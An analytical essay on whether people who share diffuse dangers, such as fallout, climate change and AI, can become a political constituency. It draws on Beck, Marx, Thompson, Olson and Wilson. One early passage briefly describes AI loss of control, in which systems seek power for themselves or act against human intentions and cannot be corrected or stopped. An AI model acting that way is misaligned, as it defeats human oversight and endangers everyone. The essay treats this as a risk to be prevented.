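# Who Can Act Politically Against Diffuse Technological Dangers, Including Those of AI

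## The question, and what a political constituency is

A political constituency, in the broad sense, is a set of people whose shared concern politicians must take into account because it affects votes, money, work or public order. Industrial workers became one during the nineteenth century. A worker in an English cotton mill in 1850 knew who set the hours, worked all day beside others with the same complaint, and could stop work together with them. A person exposed to nuclear fallout, a warming climate or an accident with artificial intelligence (AI) shares the danger with millions or billions of strangers and may have no one to strike against. Can people who share such a danger become a constituency, and if so, which people? In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the sociologist Ulrich Beck asked whether "everyone" can be a political subject at all.

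### What makes a danger diffuse

A diffuse danger is one whose causes, victims or both are spread over many people, places and years. Four features make a danger diffuse, though they don't always occur together: many causes, many victims, a long delay between cause and harm, and uncertainty about how large the harm will be or who will suffer it.

Climate change has all four. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) points out that greenhouse gases released anywhere affect the climate everywhere. They come from a vast number of individuals and institutions that have no common body to decide for them. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Gardiner notes that by 2000 the world was already committed to at least half a degree Celsius of further warming, on top of the 0.6 degrees observed by then. The damage to any one country was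 uncertain enough that some governments might wonder whether they would lose from climate change.

A handful of governments caused the fallout from nuclear weapons tests. They detonated more than 500 nuclear devices between 1945 and 1980, according to *Understanding the Legacy of Nuclear Testing*, an article from the US National Cancer Institute. Harold Beck (2000), in *External Radiation Exposure to the Population of the Continental U.S.*, estimated, county by county, the doses that Americans received from high-yield American, British and Soviet tests. The average was about 0.7 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. A dose of that size adds very little to one person's risk of cancer, and a cancer from fallout looks like any other, so scientists could estimate the number of extra cases but could not identify the victims. The harm could also take decades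 to appear. Simon, Bouville and Land (2006), in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*, wrote that exposures from fifty years earlier still affected health.

Ozone loss falls between the two. A small number of chemical companies made the chlorofluorocarbons that thinned the ozone layer, and hundreds of millions of people released them from refrigerators and spray cans. Everyone was a potential victim, usually of a skin cancer that would take decades to appear. But the uncertainty shrank quickly. Chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

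AI's place on this scale depends on the harm. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, are clearly the culprits whichever danger one fears. But Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many agents and have no single agent or acute event behind them. If every firm replaces its staff because its rivals are doing so, no one firm has caused the unemployment. Delay varies too, since some harms have already arrived and the worst remain forecasts. Uncertainty is probably greater than in the other three cases, because experts still dispute whether the worst outcomes could happen.

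How hard it is to organise against a danger depends on which of these features it has. A danger with many victims gives many potential voters a reason to oppose it, although each also has a reason to leave the effort to others (the free-rider problem). When a danger has many causes, protesters have no single target. When the harm is delayed, many of the victims are not yet born. Gardiner points out that people in different generations can never act together, as people across the globe in principle can. Nobody born in 2080 can vote or strike today, and elected politicians look ahead to the next election. Uncertainty favours whatever people are already doing, because the burdens of acting are clearer than the harms of waiting. Fallout reached almost everybody, as climate change does, but it was an easier case because three governments could end most of it by agreeing to stop nuclear testing.

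### The harms of AI and the people they fall on

Many people think first of job loss. AI systems can automate intellectual work and may, through robots, automate physical work as well. Bales grants that new tasks might make up for the lost ones, but even then workers could face unemployment or lower wages while they retrain. Harm to children includes emotional dependence on chatbots and AI-generated sexual images of minors. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage, for instance in cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation or the making of biological weapons. To show what a cyberattack can cost, Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which did not involve AI and cost £92 million. Power could become concentrated if income moves from wages to the owners of capital, if a handful of nations keep the benefits, or if automated surveillance and weapons let rulers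 govern without the consent of the ruled. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It might come through systems that seek power for themselves, or gradually, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because those who hold back lose to those who do not.

These harms fall on different people. An out-of-work translator, the parents of a thirteen-year-old and a hospital patient whose records criminals have obtained may all distrust the same companies but want quite different laws. Loss of control is the only harm that threatens everyone about equally, and it is also the hardest to picture. Wealth makes exposure even more uneven. Bales observes that rich people can buy private medical care or live in gated communities, so those with the most power to act may notice the harm least.

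In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht doubts that arguments about misuse and loss of control can sustain a popular movement by themselves. He expects that a successful movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on plain dislike of technology companies. Such a movement could easily end up pursuing those causes instead of working to prevent misuse and loss of control.

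### From a common interest to a collective agent

People can share an interest without knowing of one another. They become a constituency when politicians start to adjust to them. A constituency need not be a collective agent, which is a group organised so that it can form aims, decide and act as one. Unlike the people who breathe a polluted city's air, a trade union is a collective agent, because it can call a strike, bargain and call the strike off.

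Karl Marx, in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, an 1847 polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, described how workers who share an interest might come to act on it politically. Large industry brings many strangers together in one place. Competition for work divides them, but they share an interest in keeping wages up against the employer. So they form a combination, then the word for a union, which ends the competition among them and lets them face the employer as a group. Employers unite in response, and the scattered combinations join into larger ones. In time, the members come to value the association more than the wages that first brought them into it, and at that point it becomes political. Marx reports that English economists were amazed to see workers give up a good part of their pay to support these associations.

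Marx calls the workers "a class as against capital, but not yet for itself", and says they become a class for itself through this struggle. Later writers usually turn this into a contrast between a class "in itself", which exists in fact, and a class "for itself", which acts. *Class in Itself and Class Against Capital* (1983) objects that Marx never made that contrast. "In itself" suggests that economic life produces the group and politics only prompts it to act, whereas "against capital" includes an opponent in the description from the start. The difference matters for diffuse dangers because, on the second reading, people who share only an exposure are further from acting as a group than the mill workers were, since they have no opponent in common.

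The opposite case appears in Marx's *Eighteenth Brumaire* (1852). Millions of French peasants lived on small holdings in the same conditions. Each family worked its own plot, produced most of what it consumed and had few dealings with the rest, and Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack. Their shared interests made them a class, but they had no community or political organisation through which to assert those interests. Lewy connects the two texts in *False Consciousness Evaluated* by describing the peasants, in the earlier book's terms, as not yet a class for itself.

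The peasants were still far from powerless. Rural votes did most to make Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte president in December 1848, and Marx thought his rule rested on the peasants' support. They were therefore a constituency but not a collective agent. Marx thought that because they could not represent themselves, their representative would also be their master.

The politics of AI offers a rough parallel. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposal that would have barred the states from regulating AI. Leicht credits genuine popular opposition, which reached the senators through the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks the campaign group PauseAI played a very small part by comparison. The worried public had influenced the vote without an organisation of its own, and other people had decided what its worry meant.

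Writers disagree about whether anyone should now build that organisation. Leicht argues against it. He says politicians value turnout as a sign of a much wider public mood, not for the few thousand votes of the people who turn out, and that a movement incubated by rich funders is worthless as a sign. He would prefer narrow groups that each speak credibly for one set of people, such as artists or the young. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. It suggests that a violent attack, which PauseAI condemned, may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building such a coalition. The labour precedent gives Leicht's opponents some support. Benkler and Syed, in *Reconstructing Class Analysis*, hold that even a shared class position does not guarantee opposition, and that resistance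 has always been the work of coalitions. If even workers needed people to build those coalitions, a public with much less in common is unlikely to organise itself.

### Four conditions, and the evidence on them

These cases suggest that a group needs a recognised common interest, an identifiable opponent, organisation, and leverage to act politically. This working test does not come from any single theory, but it lets us compare very different groups on the same points.

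Recognition is part of the test because people don't act on an interest they don't perceive. Delay weakens recognition because, as Gardiner notes, people find it hard to grasp the connection between a cause and effects that come much later. AI might also weaken it if disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is happening to them.

A group needs an opponent who could grant its demand, and someone has to persuade people that this opponent has a choice. Even in the mill workers' case, this was disputed. Proudhon quoted a speaker at a meeting in Bolton who told the spinners that wages did not depend on the manufacturers, because the masters were merely the whip in the hand of necessity, by which he meant supply and demand. Marx replied that such speakers were foremen, and that the manufacturers staged these meetings and kept ordinary workers out. An AI company can make the same defence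 by blaming its pace on its competitors.

Organisation lets a group settle on one demand, hold its members to it and bargain over it. The peasants' problem was that they lacked it. Leverage is the ability to harm an opponent by withholding something it needs, such as labour, votes, purchases, land or permission. The other side can ignore a group that has no leverage, even one that is united, organised and right. The poor countries Gardiner describes are close to that position. They seem likely to suffer most from a warming climate, and they know which nations emitted most, but they are badly placed to hold those nations to account.

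A group that meets all four conditions can act, but it may still lose. The workers of Paris rose in June 1848 against a government that had every other class on its side, and by Marx's count the victors killed more than 3,000 of them and deported 15,000.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Theory can explain why a condition tends to go unmet, given certain assumptions about what people want, but it cannot establish how often real people behave that way. History is the best guide to how organisation and leverage grow, because it covers groups acting with real stakes over decades. But its cases are few and differ in too many respects for anyone to be sure which difference decided the outcome. Surveys are a fairly direct measure of recognition, which is whether people see a danger and whom they blame. They are a poor guide to salience, the weight an issue has in what a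 person does, because telling an interviewer that one is worried takes no effort.

Experiments can isolate a cause, usually the wording of a message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most power to mobilise them, while existential risk, the threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, came last in every demographic group. This finding can help a campaigner choose a leaflet, but it doesn't show whether the same people would come to a meeting or return for a second one.

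Only observed conduct, such as strikes, votes, donations and laws, shows leverage having an effect, but it rarely shows why people acted. The 99 senators voted down the ban on state laws, but the count alone doesn't show how much fear of the voters influenced each of them.

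## Ulrich Beck's comparison of risk with class, and its critics

Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in German in 1986, and the English translation followed in 1992. By "risks" he meant dangers that industry creates, such as dying forests, pesticides in food and nuclear reactors. In the first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he compares these dangers with class and asks what happens to politics when people share a hazard instead of a place in the economy.

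### Why being endangered differs from being poor

Beck starts from ownership. When a few people own the mills, owners and non-owners form opposing groups, and each group's identity comes partly from its conflict with the other. Danger does not divide people this way, because the people it harms and the people it misses have not gained at each other's expense. If pesticide gets into one family's well, the family next door has not profited from it. The neighbours are only "not-yet-affected", in Beck's phrase, because the same chemical may reach their well next year.

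The comparison is slightly unfair, because the counterpart of the mill workers' opponent, the owner, is the company that sold the pesticide that got into the well, not the lucky neighbour. Beck answers that the harm sooner or later reaches the people who caused it or profited from it, which he calls the boomerang effect. Between 1951 and 1983 West German farmers raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare. Grain yields doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth, but intensive farming often wore out the soil the farmers depended on. Similarly, landowners near a new power station keep their land, but it loses value. So risks divide people only partly, and only until the damage reaches those who gained. Beck says little about how long that takes, though it matters a great deal to the argument. If a company can count on thirty profitable years before the harm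 reaches it, the people it harms have an opponent for those thirty years, as the mill workers did.

Political organisations such as unions, employers' federations and farmers' lobbies have members to look after and opponents to bargain with. A danger that affects both sides is not the particular concern of any of them, and it upsets compromises that took them years to work out. Even a group with an obvious stake may fail to act. Beck thought that a duty to publicise smog readings should turn health resorts into campaigners for clean air, since people would not go to a smoggy place for their health, but he acknowledged that the resorts had so far argued against setting standards.

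Beck then looks for a successor to the proletariat. He thinks nineteenth-century theorists had good reason to choose industrial workers for that role, but that the labour movement has since won so much that it mostly defends its gains. In a society preoccupied with risk, the only replacement he can find is the victimisation of everyone, and he doubts that this is enough. People can ignore an intangible danger or blame a scapegoat for it, whereas someone who loses a job or a house is in trouble whether or not the water is contaminated.

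The last step in Beck's comparison concerns motive, which he sums up as "I am hungry!" for class society and "I am afraid!" for risk society. Hungry people want a share of something, while frightened people want to keep something from happening. Beck asks whether fear will hold people together as need did, and whether it will outweigh each person's private calculation of advantage. He also asks whether a frightened group can compromise and whether a little contrary information might break it up, but he leaves all these questions open. Whether the group can compromise probably depends on the danger. Negotiators can set a limit on sulphur emissions halfway between two demands, much as they would settle a pay claim, but it is hard to say what half a ban on nuclear power would be.

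### The evidence Beck gives against himself

In a footnote, Beck calls this argument incomplete because it leaves out how conflicts over risk can make people political. The chapter also contains a good deal of evidence against the argument. It describes a growing antagonism between people harmed by risks and people who make money from them, and it reports that members of different classes, parties, occupations and age groups were joining citizens' movements against nuclear energy and toxic waste. Those movements had an advantage over "everyone" because a reactor or waste dump has a known location and operator and usually needs planning permission, so its neighbours know whom to oppose and can withhold their consent.

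Beck uses the term "community of danger" for people joined only by their exposure to the same hazard. Such a community can be worldwide, as when rich countries sent their pesticides to poor ones and ate the residues in imported fruit, cocoa and tea. Beck thought that only the United Nations could ultimately hold such a community together, and he called the community's political strength an open question.

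Beck also recognizes that exposure is unequal. He writes that wealth gathers at the top of society and risk at the bottom, and that dangerous industries move to low-wage countries by design. In Villa Parisi, a Brazilian slum of 15,000 people among refineries and chemical works, the supermarkets sold gas masks. In December 1984, a toxic cloud from a chemical factory spread over the Indian city of Bhopal. By the end of that week, according to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, which Beck quotes, 3,000 people had died and as many as 200,000 had been injured.

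Beck explains why people in poorer countries often didn't oppose the hazardous industries near them. To people who had known hunger, a fertiliser plant meant food, and to their governments it meant some independence from richer countries. They could see these gains but not the poison. The people with the clearest shared exposure therefore had the strongest reasons to put up with it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that suffering alone will create a political constituency.

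### Can an anticipation act?

Beck returned to the question in a lecture in Seoul in March 2008. In *World at Risk*, he argued that climate politics does have a "revolutionary subject" in an unexpected sense, namely the anticipation of catastrophe. As evidence, he cited the Australian election of late 2007, in which he thought the prospect of climate change had moved votes, even though few Australians had felt its effects and what they knew came from scientists, politicians and the media. He also pointed to Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who had won a Nobel Prize for what Beck called a slide show. Gore and his allies had changed the world's political agenda although they were not very powerful.

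The anticipation of catastrophe cannot be an agent in the way a trade union is, because it cannot choose an aim, accept a compromise or call off an action. In both of Beck's examples, people acted, and the prospect of catastrophe gave them a reason to. It is therefore the counterpart of hunger rather than of the proletariat, which leaves open Beck's 1986 question about who could take the proletariat's place as a political agent.

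The Australian example is also weaker than Beck suggests. The unions had spent two years campaigning against the outgoing government's labour law, WorkChoices, so we can't tell from the result how many votes climate change moved by itself. Even if anticipation helped to win the election, it was not enough to get the new government's emissions trading bill through the Senate, which rejected it twice in 2009.

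The expectation of disaster also does not determine what people do about it. Beck's own lecture cites the SARS epidemic, in which fear of infection gave authoritarian measures in Asia new legitimacy. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (Mythen, 2005) describes how the American and British governments used the prospect of weapons of mass destruction to justify invading Iraq, while millions of people, alarmed by the prospect of war, marched against it. Mythen adds that worry can end in inertia and fatalism, and that opposition depends on money, education and other resources, which people have in very unequal amounts.

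The lecture's idea of "relations of definition" does more to answer the question. Marx held that relations of production, meaning who owns the factories and who must work in them, give one class power over another. Beck proposes that relations of definition do the same for risk. These are the rules and institutions that settle who decides whether something is dangerous, who must prove it and by what standard, who has a right to the information, and who pays compensation. In an example from the 1986 chapter, West Germany's council of environmental experts reported in 1985 that lead exposure was "not dangerous on average", although investigators had sometimes found dangerous concentrations in children who lived near industrial sources. Beck compares this to saying that two men ate one apple each on average when one man ate both. Parents near a smelter who read only the average would not learn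 that they shared a grievance.

Relations of definition give a community of danger something like an opponent in whoever controls the tests and thresholds. They also suggest demands that a legislature can grant, such as shifting the burden of proof to producers or opening their records. But Beck does not say who would press those demands. He calls changing these relations a Herculean task and leaves it partly to critical theory.

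He also said his hopeful picture could collapse, because people now alive would pay for climate policy while "the grandchildren of our grandchildren" would benefit. He added that a global deal might require the United States to pay enormous sums to China, its rival, and that people might prepare for the wrong disaster. A year later, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck wrote that the community of danger was already splitting over which danger counted, with many Europeans treating climate change as the urgent threat and many Americans terrorism. Anticipating a catastrophe did not unite these groups into one constituency.

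### Thompson and the bomb

Some socialists had argued over much the same question six years before Beck's book appeared. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in western Europe, and the British campaign against nuclear weapons revived. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, was one of its leaders. Thompson's *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980), written for fellow socialists, attacked the habit of tracing the arms race to the aims of a ruling class. The American and Soviet arsenals had grown from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, long after each side could destroy the other. Thompson thought that profit helped to explain this growth, but so did scientists promoting their inventions, armed services competing for budgets, and each side's use of the other's latest weapon as a reason to build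 more.

Thompson named the result "exterminism", by which he meant those features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards mass extermination without anyone intending it. He argued that imperialism's victims, the colonised people, eventually form a movement against it, whereas in the nuclear arms race each superpower confronts an equal, so the conflict produces more weapons and no liberation movement. He concluded that exterminism was not a "class issue" but a human one.

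This resembles Beck's first step, but Thompson was much more definite about who should act. He wanted an alliance of churches, trade unionists, ecologists, western Communists who had broken with Moscow, Labour supporters and east European dissidents. It had to work on both sides of the Iron Curtain, because a government could dismiss a movement confined to its own bloc as the enemy's ally.

Socialists who disagreed replied within months. Harman (1980), in *Marxism and the Missiles*, an article in the magazine *Socialist Review*, began with Thompson's proposal that Oxford and Cambridge should start the campaign because the missiles would stand near both. Harman pointed out that Britain had 12 million trade unionists and 45,000 university dons. He also denied that the arms race needed a new theory. Marx had already described capitalists as prisoners of competition, since an owner who stops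 accumulating goes bankrupt. In the same way, a government that stops arming risks humiliation and the loss of its allies. Harman argued that persuasion could not make people in that position change course, and that only a working class in revolt could make them step aside.

Other replies appeared in *New Left Review*, which had first printed the essay, and in the collection *Exterminism and Cold War*. The critic Raymond Williams warned against technological determinism, which treats weapons as if they developed by themselves and overlooks the people who chose to build them. Mike Davis returned the focus to class, arguing that American nuclear forces provided cover for interventions against revolutions in poorer countries.

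Harman is persuasive about why rulers cannot stop, but less so about workers. Twelve million trade unionists had leverage, but we can't infer from their number how many would have used it against missiles, and Thompson had noticed that job security in weapons factories mattered to the unions. Harman would have been vindicated if workers had struck over the bomb, or at least refused to build or move its parts, in large enough numbers to cause disruption.

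Thompson's alliance had the opposite weakness. It could unite people with little else in common, but most of them could withhold only their votes and their compliance. It needed to win a concession that governments would not otherwise have made. The missiles arrived in 1983 despite the protests, and the superpowers agreed in 1987 to remove them, for reasons historians still dispute.

### Does danger follow class after all?

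Beck's best-known line is that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Mythen cites the sociologist Alan Scott's reply that smog is hierarchic too if people in some districts breathe cleaner air than people in others. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the poorest residents, most of them African American, had no transport out. Mythen concludes that dangers seldom come back to harm the people who created them, and that Beck generalised from a few catastrophes, such as nuclear war, that no one can escape.

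Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, goes further and uses Beck's own theory to argue against his view of class. Curran argues that most risks come in degrees and that people with more money can buy a lower degree of risk, whereas class would stop mattering if all risks were total, as Beck tends to assume. As industry produces more hazards, the ability to avoid them becomes more valuable, so differences in wealth should matter more to people's lives than before. Curran calls the resulting groups "risk-classes". A reviewer for LSE (2017) noted the same two departures from Beck, on class and on degrees of risk, in Curran's later book.

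The argument also supplies the step that Beck thought was missing. Safe ground is scarce, so when rich households buy the houses on the hill, prices rise and other people have to live on the flood plain. One family's safety therefore leaves another less safe, which is a relation between two sides, as ownership is. But it sets the exposed against their better-off neighbours, who may not be the people who caused the flood.

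Beck replied that Curran had looked only at risks to individuals and had overlooked systemic ones, which involve states, science, the media and mobile capital. He thought "class" too mild a word for the inequality, since it misses the gulf between those who make decisions about risk and those who live with the results. Curran's claim holds where exposure falls steadily as income rises, which researchers can measure for floods or air pollution. Beck's holds where no amount of money can buy safety. AI presents both cases, because money can buy better protection from AI-enabled fraud but not from AI systems that nobody can stop.

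Even if Curran is right about who suffers from every danger, this does not show who will act against them. Marx's peasants also shared hardships but did not organise politically. If Mythen is right about resources, the most exposed people may be the least able to organise. In a later article, *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, Curran (2018) judged that Beck had influenced the study of class mainly in ways other than persuading people of his original claims.

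### Two attempts to find a class for the climate

In *On the Emergence of an Ecological Class* (2022), the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour and the Danish sociologist Nikolaj Schultz keep the idea of class but change what defines it. Marx sorted people by their place in production. Latour and Schultz think production now destroys the conditions it depends on, so they would sort people by whether they work to keep the earth habitable or go on expanding production even though this damages it. An ecological class would include farmers, activists, scientists and anyone else working to keep the earth habitable. Like earlier rising classes, it would have to struggle over its own definition.

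Latour and Schultz's proposal gives the class an opponent, which Beck's "everyone" lacks, but it is harder to say who belongs to the class. A mill worker was a worker whether or not he thought about it, and he joined other workers at the mill every morning. A car worker who fishes in the river at weekends belongs on both sides of Latour and Schultz's line, and nothing in daily life forces him to choose. Their proposal would look right if people's dependence on a particular place predicted their votes and alliances better than their job or income did, and if those people built lasting organisations. They present the class as something still to come, so the absence of such organisations does not refute them, but they have no example yet.

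Matthew Huber, an American geographer, returns the focus to production in *Climate Change as Class War* (2022). He argues that the people who own and control steel works, power stations and fertiliser plants are responsible for most emissions, and that spreading the blame over consumers is a mistake. He thinks professionals have led the climate movement badly, by trying to teach people the science and making them feel guilty about what they buy. He looks instead to workers, because they are the majority, can stop production, and would gain from cheap public energy and secure jobs. Huber would begin with electricity, because cutting emissions depends on it and American power workers already have strong unions.

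Of the candidates in this debate, Huber's has the most leverage, and its opponent is easy to name. Its weak point is that its members may lack a common interest in moving away from fossil fuels. Beck had observed that West German industry played up the threat of job losses to keep emission rules lax, and a union at a coal-fired power station has good reason to take such a threat seriously. Huber needs cases in which energy workers used their power to speed up the move away from fossil fuels, not just to protect fossil fuel jobs.

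Huber's strategy also leaves Beck's original question unanswered, because it doesn't require workers to fear climate change or feel united with everyone else it threatens. Huber wants them to fight for lower bills and better work, and relies on the right programme to reduce emissions as well. That may be the strategy's great strength, since Beck was probably right that fear unites people less reliably than need. But workers who want cheap electricity will support climate policy only while it is compatible with low prices, and if coal becomes cheaper, they will have a reason to choose coal.

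## Why people who share an interest often fail to act on it

Beck doubted that a shared danger alone could lead people to act together, because they had no common opponent and fear was a weak bond. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson raised the free-rider problem, which remains even when a group has an obvious opponent and agrees completely about what it wants. The members of a large group will usually do nothing for it, because doing nothing is the sensible choice. Each of them will enjoy the higher wage or the cleaner river if others win it, and one person's help will hardly change whether they do.

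Olson was arguing against Marxists, who expected workers to act as a class once they saw their interest, and against American political scientists who thought that groups act when necessary to further their common goals. He deliberately assumed that everyone in the group agreed perfectly. If people who agree about everything fail to act, people with ordinary disagreements will find it even harder.

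### When one member will pay for everyone

Take a single member who is deciding whether to pay for the whole effort alone. Let V be the value of success to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to this member, and C the cost. The member gains by paying if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C/V.

Olson gives the example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. If the rebate is worth $1 million in total to a county's owners and the lobbying costs $100,000, anyone who owns more than a tenth of the county's property gains even by paying the whole cost alone. If the county instead has 5,000 owners with equal shares, each gets $200, and none of them has a reason to spend $100,000 on lobbying.

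Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test. In an "intermediate" group nobody does, but the members are few enough to notice who isn't contributing, so they may reach a bargain. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and Olson expected it to get nothing without some further incentive. A larger group also costs more to organise, since somebody has to find the members, bargain with them and pay for an office.

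Even a privileged group tends to buy too little of what it wants. A paying member will stop when the last dollar returns only a dollar to that member. If five firms have equal stakes, the firm that pays will stop when another dollar would still bring the group almost five dollars. The member with the most at stake also ends up paying most of the bill, because the others can enjoy what it has already bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries seemed to bear more than their share of NATO's costs.

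### A safety rule, with invented figures

In an invented example, a safety rule is worth $200 to each of 100 million households and would cost five companies $2 billion each. The households would gain $20 billion in all and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the total benefit would be twice the total cost. The example also assumes that a $50 million campaign would decide whether the rule is adopted, and that the chance of success rises in proportion to spending.

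Each dollar then changes the odds by one in 50 million, which is worth $0.000004 to a household with $200 at stake and $40 to a company with $2 billion at stake. A household that gives a dollar loses nearly all of it, whereas any one of the companies would make a large profit by paying for the entire campaign. In Olson's inequality, a company's fraction of the stake is one-fifth and must exceed 1/200, while a household's is one in 100 million and must exceed 1/400.

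The households could afford the campaign. Fifty cents from each would pay for it, and each would get $200 in return. A dollar spent supporting the rule is worth $400 to the households together, while a dollar spent opposing it is worth only $200 to the companies together. The companies still have the advantage because their $200 is split among only five companies, while the $400 is split among 100 million households.

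This calculation simplifies real politics. Politicians care about votes as well as money, the last million dollars of a campaign usually achieves less than the first, and five rival companies may each hope that another will pay. But the calculation gives a company ten million times the incentive of a household, and these corrections would have to be enormous to close that gap. The assumed size of the campaign is realistic enough. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers in the AI industry.

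### Rewards for members only

Olson explained the large organisations that do exist by selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for people who don't. In one of his examples, American veterans' organisations lobbied the government for a bonus that any veteran could collect, but only members and their guests could use the clubs, taverns and dance halls. The American Legion also sold its members group insurance. Olson thought veterans joined for the company and recognition, and that the organisations' political power was a by-product. Unions overcame the same problem partly by making membership compulsory.

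Friends' approval can also be a selective incentive, because friends can give it to people who take part and withhold it from those who don't. Olson thought this worked only where people knew one another, so a large group could use it only if it was a federation of small ones. If he is right, a national campaign will get more work out of a hundred local branches, where people notice who is absent, than out of a mailing list with a million names.

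People exposed to a diffuse danger share no tavern or workplace from which they could exclude those who don't join. They can probably act most easily through organisations that already exist for other purposes, such as churches, unions and parents' associations, because these have already done the work of organising people. But these organisations have their own priorities, and a danger that threatens everyone may not be among them.

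Olson's book ends with the "forgotten groups" that have no lobby, including consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and the multitudes with an interest in peace. Some of these groups soon organized. By 1971 Americans had founded Friends of the Earth, Common Cause and Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, and had marched in very large numbers against the war in Vietnam. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but zero is certainly too low. In laboratory games where players can keep their money or put some into a common fund, they typically put in about half at first and less in later rounds. Olson's argument gives us good reason to expect that a large group will do less for itself than a small group with the same amount at stake, but not that it will do nothing.

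### A bigger stake, and people who count strangers

Free riding can persist even when the danger is serious, because one person's effort barely changes the chance of success. Suppose success is worth $10,000 to each person, and one activist raises its chance by one in 100 million. The activist's expected gain, the stake multiplied by the change in probability, is a hundredth of a cent. If success would instead save the activist's life, valued at $10 million, the expected gain would be ten cents, which is still less than the cost of taking a bus to a meeting.

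In a footnote about movements that work for a utopia, Olson allowed one exception, for infinite benefits, since even a minute share of one could exceed what a member gives up. That exception doesn't cover avoiding human extinction, because people don't behave as if their own deaths were infinitely bad. They accept some risk of dying to drive to work, for example. A purely selfish person therefore has little reason to campaign even against extinction.

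Olson argued that even an unselfish person wouldn't contribute. A farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own would still not cut his output to raise the price of grain, because no one would notice the difference. Olson compared such a sacrifice to holding back a flood with a pail.

This part of the argument is much weaker, because an effect too small for any one person to notice can be large when added up over enough people. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this point about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). As an electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people the result affects rises in proportion, so the two changes cancel out. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2005) welcomed an early version of the paper and concluded that, for voters with "social" preferences, the expected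 value of voting does not depend on the size of the electorate.

An activist has much more reason to act if she also counts other people's gains. If 300 million other people would each gain $10,000, success is worth $3 trillion to them, and a one-in-100-million chance of it is worth $30,000. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan allowed for people who care less about strangers than about themselves. An activist who counts a stranger's gain at a thousandth of her own would still value that chance at $30, which may be enough to justify spending an evening on the cause.

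A danger that threatens everybody therefore gives an altruist the most reason to act, because that reason grows with the number of people at risk, but it gives Olson's selfish member the least. So the first people to act against a diffuse danger may not be the most exposed. They may be the ones who care most about strangers or who take small probabilities most seriously, and in either case they will not be typical of the public they want to speak for.

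The altruist's $30,000 also depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the campaign would do good, and if the campaign is equally likely to do harm, the expected gain is zero. It also assumes a real chance, however small, of making a difference. The Crooked Timber post acknowledges that this leaves open why people vote when one side is bound to win. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's reasoning can't explain those votes, since the chance of deciding a lopsided election is far smaller than in a close one. Duty or habit probably explains more of them. An altruist who accepts the calculation still has to compare the campaign with other uses of her evening.

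### Who gains, who pays, and who speaks for the rest

Voting is a special case because it takes so little effort. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's claim that eighteenth-century Englishmen would have voted twenty to one to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. A latent group can therefore influence elections even though it could never pay for a lobbying office. In a 1971 appendix, Olson agreed with the economist Richard Wagner that politicians looking for votes may pass laws for consumers or farm labourers who have no lobby, but added that organised groups still do much better.

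The political scientist James Q. Wilson based a typology on this contrast in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection he edited. He classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many.

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| A few get the benefits | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight it out, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: the winners lobby and hardly anyone resists, as with import quotas that protect sugar growers |
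| Many share the benefits | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised minority resists a rule that would help a scattered majority, as car makers resisted safety standards | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with state pensions |

The safety rule in the invented example falls in the same category as the car makers' case. Olson's reasoning suggests that such rules should hardly ever pass, yet the United States passed many of them in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, who take up the cause of people who haven't organised and get votes, a reputation or personal satisfaction in return. In 1965 Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed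 a car safety law that September, although American drivers had not organised to demand it.

In terms of the four conditions, Nader helped millions of drivers recognise a shared interest and gave them an opponent, General Motors, which became easier to oppose when it had him followed. He had little leverage himself, so he relied on senators and journalists who had more. Entrepreneurs of this kind depend on a scandal or an accident to get attention. That attention fades, but the companies' lawyers are still there two years later, when an agency writes the detailed standards.

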